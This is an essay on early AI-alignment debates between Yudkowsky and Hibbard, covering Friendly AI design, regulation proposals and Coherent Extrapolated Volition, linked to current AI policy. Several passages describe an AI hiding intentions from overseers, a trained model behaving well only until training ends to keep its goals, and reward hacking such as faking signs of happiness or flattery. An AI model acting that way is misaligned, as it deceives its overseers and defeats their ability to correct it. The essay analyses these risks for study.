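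If all the programmers share a prejudice, it will also produce a regularity in their judgments, so the AI needs some further way to tell prejudice from moral insight. Yudkowsky hoped that much moral disagreement would disappear as people's reasoning and knowledge improved. He imagined a planet where two groups, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly AI could settle the matter by finding out which side is safer.

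In the ideal case, this would leave programmers with only one real choice, whether to build a Friendly AI at all, because every team that did the technical work properly would end up with the same one. It would then hardly matter who chose the goals. But the road dispute is easy to settle because both sides want the same thing. Facts alone can't settle a dispute between people who would still want different things after learning all of them, and Yudkowsky allowed that designers might have to accept less than complete convergence.

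### Checking how the AI came to have its goals

In the most ambitious part of the design, "causal validity semantics", the AI applies the same scrutiny to itself, examining how each part of its goal system came about and whether that was a good reason for having it. Source code has no special authority in Yudkowsky's design. The AI treats a line of code only as evidence that the programmer thought the line was a good idea. For example, programmers could not make a mature AI crave ice cream by writing the craving into its code, unless telling it to crave ice cream would have worked as well.

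This gives the AI a way to tell an improvement from a corruption. It can accept a change to its goals that comes from something the programmers have learned, and regard the new version as a legitimate successor, but it should want to repair goals changed by a malfunction. It can also look for errors in the methods it uses to find errors. Yudkowsky thought it could even discover that building an AI without self-interest had been a mistake, and correct the mistake.

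The difficulty is that the goal system judges itself. Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable, but required the system to at least meet its own standards. A system with bad standards might also pass that test. He thought an AI with a sound core, meaning a real goal of being Friendly, could correct any number of surface errors. The programmers would still have to get the core right before the AI could help them.

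### Safeguards that the AI would agree to

Yudkowsky didn't think programmers could force a rule on an AI that could rewrite itself. He wanted the AI and its programmers to reach the same conclusions about which safeguards it needed, and called this "unity of will".

Humans find such agreement difficult because they take their own side. If John Doe says his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", Sally Smith will hear it as advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people can often agree about how far to trust a third person. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could judge itself with the same detachment and see that it was a new, untested system that needed watching.

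The main example in *Creating Friendly AI* is a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. The AI is supposed to consider a future version of itself that believes it has a good excuse for hiding something. That version is more likely to have gone wrong than to have a good excuse, so the AI should help build a safeguard now to stop it. The safeguard has to work even when the future version disagrees, because otherwise it would depend on judgment that might have failed.

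Yudkowsky suggested a "poor man's flight recorder", which would write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage that the AI could not alter. A full flight recorder would let people verify everything the AI had ever done, but doing so could take as much computing power as the AI had used in its whole existence. The summary would work only if it revealed an intention to hide something before the AI could act on that intention, and only if a human recognized it.

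Yudkowsky did not want the rule to last forever, because he could imagine good reasons for a much more intelligent AI to conceal its actions. One option was to let the AI ignore the rule once it judged that it had superhuman intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He thought this was probably safe, since an AI has no human tendency to flatter itself, but a young AI could overrate its abilities even without vanity.

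He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI would imagine itself with false beliefs, faulty hardware or an instinct to kill, and work out whether it would have stayed Friendly. The AI could test this by running a damaged copy of itself, but the copy might try to escape. The best alternative he had was a "shadowself" whose every thought the real AI could read, though he was not sure how to make this safe and thought only a mature AI should try it.

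All these safeguards help a well-meaning team oversee its AI, but they provide no check on the team itself. Yudkowsky rejected government regulation in the same book, so outsiders would have had to rely on the programmers' honesty and skill.

### What the AI should value

For most of the book, Yudkowsky assumed what he called "volition-based Friendliness". The AI would avoid causing people pain, death or changes they had not agreed to, and would try to intervene when it saw these happening. It would also try to do what people asked. In the most extreme version, a superintelligence he called a Sysop would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space, and would make it physically impossible to harm someone without their permission.

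This would return many, but not all, moral questions to the individuals concerned. Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about citizens whom nobody may interfere with without their consent. A citizen who goes insane may suffer for an immense time, too damaged to ask for help. Yudkowsky wondered whether the citizen could have foreseen this and authorized help in advance. He regarded such cases as fine details that a Friendly AI would still have to get right.

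His "actual definition of Friendliness" went further and, as Hibbard summarized it in his 2003 critique, required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate their minds into three layers. The "panhuman" layer is common to everyone, the "gaussian" layer covers traits that vary by degree between people, and the "personality" layer is particular to the individual. The AI would then combine the panhuman and gaussian layers of many people and work towards "normative altruism", roughly the altruism that an ideal reasoner would reach from that starting point.

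Leaving out the personality layer would keep the programmers' quirks from determining the outcome. This fits Yudkowsky's statement that the Singularity should be the product of humanity, not only of the individuals who created it. It also gives the public a strange part in choosing the goals, because everyone's mind would contribute to them without anyone voting. He replaced this definition in 2004 with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which also draws on the whole of humanity.

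### Hibbard's technical objections

Part of Hibbard's critique concerned the institute's guidelines, a short set of design recommendations based on the book. They describe how an AI should treat "valid" causes, "good" decisions and "mistaken" goals, but he found no rigorous definitions of these words there or in the book. The programmers or the AI would have to define them, and a wealthy company could choose definitions that suited it. This problem is especially serious for causal validity semantics, because the AI can't tell an improvement from a corruption until someone decides which causes are valid.

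Yudkowsky agreed that the definitions were missing and described the book as "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would have to be stated entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he could not yet do this. But he didn't think better definitions would restrain a company that didn't want to cooperate, and he worried more about well-meaning people who got the definitions wrong.

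He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. In 2001 he had argued that a robust design would reduce the skill its programmers needed. The two claims are compatible, since a good design might tolerate mistakes in teaching the AI and still be extremely hard to build. But if researchers need that much understanding, an ordinary team is much less likely to be able to use the design safely.

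Hibbard also objected that only a superintelligence could study human minds in the way the definition required. Until then, the AI would learn from whatever values its programmers gave it. Yudkowsky answered that a young Friendly AI should not act in the real world. If it had to, it should do what the programmer said, perhaps with a right of veto. He accepted that the theory would be incomplete until it specified how to teach the AI.

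This answer works for an AI that stays in the laboratory until it understands Friendliness. It is less convincing for the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected, because the AI's provisional values would have to guide it correctly throughout the takeoff.

The two men also disagreed about intelligence. Hibbard thought the book relied too much on Bayesian reasoning and that intelligence had to develop from sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement follows from Bayesian reasoning, as it does when the AI gives up on flashing its monitor. He compared "non-Bayesian reasoning" to a perpetual motion machine, though he granted he could be wrong.

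They were partly addressing different questions. Bayes' theorem describes how a system should revise its confidence in a theory, but Hibbard was asking how a machine comes to have useful theories at all. Later events have favored him on that practical question. Today's leading systems learn from data, and often from rewards, without engineers writing out explicit probabilities for them to reason with.

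### How far the design applies to trained networks

Yudkowsky's whole design depends on separating the AI's beliefs about Friendliness, which change with new evidence, from its goal, which stays the same. Training a neural network with rewards blurs this distinction. Developers adjust the network's numbers to make successful behavior more likely, and the adjustment can change the network's goals as well as its knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that positive feedback should not be able to alter an AI's supergoals or wipe out entire systems of thought, which he said could happen in a neural network.

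Developers can still train a model to say that its values may be mistaken and that it welcomes correction. These statements sound like external reference semantics, but they could be a habit of speech with little effect on the model's behavior when a correction conflicts with something else it has learned. Developers have to test the model in such conflicts to find out. They also have to test for unity of will, because a model's agreement to be monitored may reflect a stable preference or repeat the answer that earned rewards in training.

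Some models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something close to the poor man's flight recorder. This record has the weakness Yudkowsky described, because no one can notice a harmful plan unless it appears in the text.

Developers can retrain a network without its consent, so its consent matters less than it did in Yudkowsky's design, but only as long as retraining works as intended. A network that had settled goals and knew it was in training would have the same reason as the car-painting AI to prevent a change to those goals. It might be able to do this without resisting openly, by behaving as its developers wanted until training ended. They would then find it hard to tell from its behavior whether they had given it good goals.

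## Bill Hibbard's case for democratic control (2001–2006)

Bill Hibbard worried more about people who would succeed in building a machine that served only themselves than about the people Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for, who wanted a benevolent machine but might fail to build one. He expected rich organizations to own the strongest AIs and to give the machines the organizations' own values unless voters, acting through government, made them do otherwise.

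Hibbard (2001) first published his proposal, *Super-intelligent Machines*, in a computer graphics magazine. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted their basic emotion to be love for all humans. He preferred this to fixed laws like Asimov's because laws are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes like a lawyer. He thought people would support regulations requiring machines to have this emotion, as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

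### Why the strongest machines would serve their owners

Hibbard argued that a machine would get much of its power from knowing people. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) estimated that a human can know about 200 people well, whereas a machine in constant conversation with everyone could predict and manipulate whole economies and elections. He also expected a near-monopoly, based on the rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. A service with twice as many users as another is worth four times as much, so users and money flow towards it.

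Hibbard thought large differences in intelligence would strain democracy, because people had moved towards equal rights partly as a result of their roughly equal intelligence. In 2001 he wrote that the highest recorded IQ is about twice the average, while the largest computer might have 10,000 or 100,000 times the power of an average one. If money could buy intelligence on that scale, its owners could use it to make more money and buy still more.

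In his 2003 critique, Hibbard argued that well-meaning researchers would be little protection, because wealthy organizations would get hold of any breakthrough. Researchers would publish it, sell it or make it as employees. A government might also seize it, as he said had happened with research on codes in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on $5 billion computers, which no individual researcher could afford. Yudkowsky replied that he was not for sale at any price, but that he controlled only his own choices.

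Hibbard was right about ownership. A few large companies build most of the leading AIs, and they spend billions of dollars on computers. It is less certain that an AI will share its owner's values. A company can make money from an AI that treats customers honestly, so a company that wants profit doesn't have to build an AI whose supergoal is profit. But the company still decides what the AI should do when the company's interests conflict with the public's.

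Hibbard wanted a popular movement as well as a government agency because he thought lobbyists usually decide an issue when the public isn't paying attention. His models for the movement were the environmental and consumer safety movements. In the slides for *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, he called for "collective, democratic control over technology". In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006), he complained that a conference meant to inform people about AI had no speaker in favor of regulating it. He later added in *Open Source AI* that open designs would discourage corruption.

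### Yudkowsky's objections to regulation

In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put a minus sign beside the heading "Regulation". He expected a committee to enforce whichever guidelines sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", such as a version of Asimov's laws that the AI could never override. People who thought this way would see an AI's uncertainty about its goals, or its ability to rewrite itself, as a loophole, so their law might ban the features he believed would make an AI safe.

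He granted that a review board could do some good without understanding the subject better than the best researchers. It only had to be more competent than one of the leading projects. But it would also impose its ideas on all the others, so he still preferred to rely on the brightest researchers.

He also doubted that inspectors could check what mattered, which was whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they told the AI what was good. Inspectors might only be able to confirm that a design included external reference semantics. He compared such a law with one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into largely self-contained parts. Programmers who understood the idea would try to follow it anyway, and the others would write code that only looked modular.

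These are good objections to a law that prescribes how to build a Friendly AI, but they are weaker against a law that requires designers to explain, before they run their system, why it is safe. An inspector can find a flaw in that explanation without a complete theory of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers also depended on talent mattering more than funding. He had argued a few pages earlier that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but does not obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one. Eventually, people could build an AI with much less skill than they would need to make it Friendly. If funding then mattered more than talent, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. This is close to the future Hibbard described, and to how the field has developed. The leading companies employ very able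 people, but ability is no longer enough to lead the field without an enormous computing budget.

Instead of regulation, Yudkowsky proposed "selective support", which meant building Friendly AI and persuading other projects to do the same. Supporters could start without first winning political power, but they could not stop a project they failed to persuade. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce the institute's design without government action.

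### Accident or conflict of interest

In May 2003, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was worrying about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world on purpose and the problem is people doing it by accident. He thought people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone who wanted an AI to serve a company's profits would lack the understanding to make it do even that. The AI would do something its owner never intended, and could kill the owner along with everyone else.

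He also believed that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair set. He argued that such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and so would find a way to cooperate. In this puzzle, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. This is the least convincing part of his reply, because he gave no evidence that technical understanding makes people generous, and people who understand the puzzle can still betray each other.

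Hibbard's argument about moral progress is harder to answer. He pointed out that the early twentieth century was barbaric by today's standards, and that later generations will almost certainly say the same about the present. He thought it would be as unfair for one civilization to fix its morality for the next billion years as for one person to do so. Even a fair vote on an AI's goals could fix morality in this way, so he wanted an AI capable of moral improvement. He argued that an AI rewarded for human happiness would change along with people's ideas of what made them happy.

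Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered the next day.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power also depends on efficient algorithms, but powerful organizations will learn the essential ones because nobody has kept important algorithms secret for long. |
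| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone's technology improves at about the same rate. | He asked where this had come from, since his book discussed how AIs would evolve and how to train young ones. |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building a safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People expect them to do this for nuclear power. It will not be simple, but without it AIs will be unsafe. |
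| Officials can identify choices on which society and the builders disagree, and these matter more than the builders' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

Hibbard's case depends most on the claim about government workers, and the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. Inspectors can check a reactor because physicists know a great deal about how reactors fail, but nobody in 2003 had similar knowledge about superhuman AI. The builders would lack that knowledge too. If nobody can tell whether a design is safe, there is little reason to let its designers decide alone whether to run it.

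Yudkowsky limited his claim to the machines that worried him, those capable of a hard takeoff. If a powerful organization owned a program that had major social effects but could not rapidly improve itself, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". His claim therefore does not refute Hibbard's argument as it applies to AI that changes society without a hard takeoff.

### One enforceable rule

On May 26, 2003, Hibbard compared banning AI, leaving it alone and regulating it. He thought a ban would fail because people wanted the wealth AI could produce and outlaws would build it anyway. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, though he showed no calculation. Even so, he did not want to regulate current research, because nothing yet approached real intelligence. He expected no serious political demand for rules until machines began to surprise people. This was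 a good forecast. European negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI in December 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Hibbard also considered the risk that rules would slow law-abiding projects and let a secret one win. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could outspend almost anyone. Once the public had seen intelligent machines, he could imagine a federal project on the scale of the defense budget, then about $400 billion a year. He called countries that refused to regulate a "disturbing problem", and hoped that the richer democracies would build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one.

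Yudkowsky's standard challenge to people who wanted regulation was to propose "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said nobody had yet managed it. Hibbard sent a draft three days later.

The draft applied to any machine that could learn and could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. The machine's only initial reinforcement value, the thing it learns to increase, had to be "human happiness". Experts in human behavior would train an algorithm to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the algorithm's output would be the machine's reward.

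Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. He wanted a number low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a human and high enough to exclude ordinary computing. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they don't learn. The owner of another harmless program could apply for an exemption and let inspectors see how it worked. Courts would settle disputes.

He described a strict and a looser way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only the government could develop learning machines above the limit, through a project like the Manhattan Project. Rival teams could work on competing designs, and the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews. The looser version kept the government project but also let private projects apply for licenses. Inspectors would work inside the private design teams, and the designers would have to convince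 them that each design complied.

To find illegal projects, Hibbard proposed starting with chip factories, because there are few of them. They could build a check into every chip faster than *N*/*M*, where *M* was 1,000 or 10,000, which meant 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations per second if *N* was 10¹⁵. If a chip detected that it was part of a large cluster working on one problem, it would stop unless it had an inspection certificate. The government could also restrict the fastest chips to inspected data centers. Hibbard admitted that he opposed a similar scheme for protecting copyright. He thought police could also recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many experts, and experts quarrel. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

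Hibbard said he had no experience in law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. He also listed events that could disrupt the plan. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit, or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

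This was a serious answer to the challenge, because an inspector can measure a computer's speed and check a license, and both rules could slow down a reckless project whichever theory of Friendliness turned out to be right. The happiness requirement would write one theory of safe AI into law, so it depends much more on that theory being right. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 against writing such a theory into law, and he attacked the requirement within two hours.

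Yudkowsky attacked the appeal to voters in the same message, writing that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another member of the SL4 list, had already complained that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard said this contempt reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought movements that claimed to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always led to misery once they had power.

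Voters' ignorance is a smaller problem for Hibbard's plan than these replies suggest, because expert inspectors, not voters, would judge the designs. The public, through its representatives, would require that the machines serve everyone and that somebody check that they do. Under the strict version of the plan, the government would also build the machines.

### The smiling-faces objection

A machine rewarded for signs of happiness may find ways to produce those signs without making people happy. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could satisfy Hibbard's rule by drugging people, or by replacing them with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do this.

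Hibbard replied that only a crude machine, reacting to each reward as it came, would behave like that. An intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, freedom and meaningful work. He compared this to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values her in much richer ways. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

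Hibbard's example is circular. He would reject the doll because he cares about his wife and values the sound as a sign that she is happy. A machine that valued the sound for its own sake could understand all this about him and still prefer the tape recording.

Yudkowsky returned to the objection in a 2006 draft book chapter, using the example of a galaxy filled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognize facial expressions better than any human and would certainly not be fooled. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

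Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley face, but argued that it might still put them in the same category. Suppose that programmers show an AI three human smiles as positive examples and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. Much later, the AI comes across a molecular smiley face. None of the old examples was a molecular smiley, so they fit both a rule that counts only human smiles and a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile, and can't show which rule the AI has learned.

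In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counted the possible rules for sorting pictures into "smile" and "not a smile". A picture 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. Each rule must put every picture in one category or the other, so there are 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible rules. Each labeled example only halves that number. The AI's choice among the remaining rules therefore depends almost entirely on its built-in preferences, which may not match what its programmers had in mind.

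He illustrated the danger with a story that he could not trace to a source and that may be untrue. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks on 100 photographs, and it correctly sorted another 100 new ones. When the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognize the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

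Yudkowsky had the better of this argument. Intelligence helps an AI work out what people mean by "smile", but does not make that meaning its goal. The concept has proved easier to learn than he implied. Today's language models can explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But training a model to win approval has produced a mild form of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

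Hibbard had already begun to change his design. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognized. A separate process would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness the AI had recognized. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He later suggested that the AI could also manufacture agreement, using tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

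In June 2006, Hibbard said he no longer supported hard-wired recognition of emotions, although he was not sure it would end badly. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version of his proposal. That version would, for example, count the dead as maximally unhappy and combine people's happiness using something like an average, so that the AI could not raise its score simply by creating more people.

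The dead have to count because the AI could otherwise raise average happiness by killing unhappy people. If three people's happiness is 8, 6 and 1 out of 10, their average is 5. If the AI killed the third person and ignored the death, the average would rise to 7. If the dead person counted as 0, it would fall to about 4.7, so the AI would have no reason to kill. Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, so that the AI would concentrate on people who needed help.

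These changes prevent only failures that somebody has already thought of. Yudkowsky compared them to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, because the AI would still have to decide what counted as a happy human.

Hibbard's later technical work addressed the difficulty more directly. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he proposed that an AI should build a model of its surroundings and score the state of the world in that model, instead of scoring the signals it received. It would then gain nothing by feeding itself false signals. The proposal resembles Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of a goal that refers to something outside the AI's mind, but the designers must still specify what the AI should look for in its model. Hibbard's self-published book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also covers agents that learn a model of their own values. These values can change over time without giving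 the agent a reason to remove the part of its design that changes them.

If Congress had enacted the 2003 draft, American law would have required a method that Hibbard gave up three years later. Legislators could have amended the law, but the episode supports Yudkowsky's warning about writing a theory of Friendliness into law. It is a much weaker argument against licenses and inspections, which don't depend on how the machine measures happiness.

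Hibbard still wanted regulation a decade later. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), he said it would be absurd to license automatic weapons and leave superhuman AI unregulated. But he had become more worried about the details of regulation. The 1933 law regulating American banks was 37 pages long and the 2010 law was 848, an increase he blamed on lawyers for the regulated businesses. He expected companies that owned AIs to use them to make the rules more complicated, and thought an informed public was the best defense.

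### The draft rule and current law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets a computing threshold, but for the total operations used in training rather than for speed. Regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that total.

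Hibbard's rule would therefore be far stricter on today's hardware. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At that speed, ten thousand of these chips would pass the European total in less than twelve days. The H100 is about fifteen times slower in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use to rank supercomputers, so a speed limit has to specify the type of operation.

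Hibbard's rule would therefore apply to anyone who trained even a small program on one such chip. His proposed limit on open sales would reach even further, because he thought 10¹² operations per second should be plenty for a chip close to its user, and many phones now exceed that. Any fixed speed limit becomes stricter as hardware improves. The European total can instead become too lenient, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The European Commission can change the number in response.

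One advantage of a speed limit is that inspectors can look for a large cluster of chips before anybody uses it, whereas a limit on total training operations depends on the developer keeping an honest count. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used both measures, requiring companies to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, 100,000 times Hibbard's limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

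European legislators also avoided the weakest part of Hibbard's draft by not specifying what an AI should value, which makes a mistaken theory of Friendliness less likely to become law. They instead require developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But regulators still have to judge whether a developer's tests reveal how the AI will behave, which is close to the difficulty Yudkowsky raised in 2001.

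The United States has relied more on voluntary checks. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order signed in June lets the federal government spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, if their developers agree. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in September to a confidential process and asked President Trump to publish the framework. Hibbard would probably have agreed, since he told Muehlhauser that developers should make their designs and test results transparent to the public.

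Later that month, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

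These auditors are only a partial substitute for Hibbard's inspectors, who would have worked for the government and could have refused to approve a design. Companies will hire the auditors themselves under a voluntary agreement. An auditor may still catch a dangerous mistake, which was Yudkowsky's concern. But Hibbard worried about a company whose interests conflicted with the public's, and an auditor who depends on that company for work is less able to challenge it.

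Hibbard ended his 2003 draft with a section on "the consent of the governed". That idea also returned in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hibbard had rejected a ban because he thought it would be impossible to enforce, and wanted development to continue under regulation. The signatories did not specify who would enforce their ban or how to determine whether the public had agreed to lift it, and Hibbard would have left both decisions to elected governments.

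## Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004): taking goals from all of humanity

About a year after he and Hibbard argued over voters and regulation, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligence should take its goals from everyone alive. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky still expected a few specialists to build the AI, but he called such programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. CEV was meant to let them write the AI's code without choosing its values.

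CEV replaced Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendliness. It covers only the choice of goal. He thought this was harder than keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, but easier than giving an AI any goal that would not lead it to kill everyone. He said very little about how to write the program.

### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky's basic example is a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, though handing it to him would not help him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

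Extrapolating a volition means working out this better-informed choice. In the box example, that requires adding only one fact. Yudkowsky's full proposal is to imagine people who know more, think faster, are more like the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". He included the last condition because people form their opinions partly by interacting with one another, so modeling each person alone would give the wrong answer.

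The wish to be a better person is the most contentious of the four. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, then makes up the justification that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat each other this way, because humans are bad at guessing what their friends would want on reflection and too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be carrying out his real wishes. But Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI needed different precautions. He saw little moral difference between the AI shooting Fred and granting him a fatal wish because Fred had told it to stop arguing.

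### When the AI would act

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far an AI could rely on an extrapolated wish. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a woman has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a man would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if nobody offered. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as somebody told him about the diamond, which is a short distance. At a medium distance, he would need years of education before he agreed, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

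Wishes have "coherence" when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. Coherence differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a slight, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%.

An invented village of ten people shows how this might work. Six of them want to drink from the old well and four from the new one, but none of them knows that the old well has arsenic in it. If they knew, all ten would immediately accept the explanation and choose the new well. The AI would act, perhaps by closing the old well.

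The villagers also disagree about the market. Six would slightly prefer to move it to the riverbank, though they would grumble about either site. One woman strongly objects because her parents' graves are there, and the other three don't care. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but suppose the AI scores the strength of each wish out of 10 and halves the score if the wish is muddled. The six villagers' wishes are muddled and score 2 each, so their total of 12 is halved to 6. The woman's objection scores 9, so the market stays where it is.

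Finally, the villagers are wondering whether to leave for the city. In about half of the futures that the AI considers likely, nearly all the villagers come to want to leave, and in the other half nearly all want to stay. Which outcome occurs depends on choices they haven't made yet. The AI would keep both options open and wait.

To illustrate distance, Yudkowsky supposed an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. In general, he wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, he wanted a young AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

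The outcome in the market example depends on how the AI weighs people's wishes. If it did not halve muddled wishes, the six villagers would win by 12 to 9. At first, the programmers would have to decide how much to discount muddled wishes and how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

### A first version that humanity could replace

Yudkowsky hoped to make the programmers' choices temporary. He called their method of extrapolation the "initial dynamic", and its main purpose was to find out what people would want in its place. He summed up the instruction as "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, a legislature or no AI. If people's extrapolated volitions rejected the whole idea, the system would replace itself or shut down.

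He found a flaw in his first draft within two days. His rules about coherence worked like a political compromise, and if people also had to compromise over changing the rules, they might never escape the programmers' first attempt. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely if they agreed strongly enough. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it protects people like the woman with the family graves less, because a large enough majority could remove the rule that protects her.

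Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable versions of the initial dynamic might settle into different final versions, each best by its own standards. He didn't mind this, as long as the result was a good place to live.

The programmers might want to see the result before they let the AI act on it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure this was wise. If Americans from 1800 could see the year 2000, even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery had been a mistake. A judge from the present might likewise veto a better future because it was shocking. But without a judge, no human would check the result before it became irreversible.

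Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to run the AI, but not keep adjusting it until they liked what it planned to do. Even refusing gives them some influence if they can then try another version, so he suggested a limit of about three attempts. Choosing one of three outcomes conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, compared with 4 bits for choosing one of sixteen. The Last Judge would add oversight, but it would not be independent if the programmers also chose the judge.

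### Giving people no reason to fight

Yudkowsky wanted a design that gave people no motive to fight over the AI. If an AI is going to impose its builders' values, everyone else has a reason to race or sabotage the builders.

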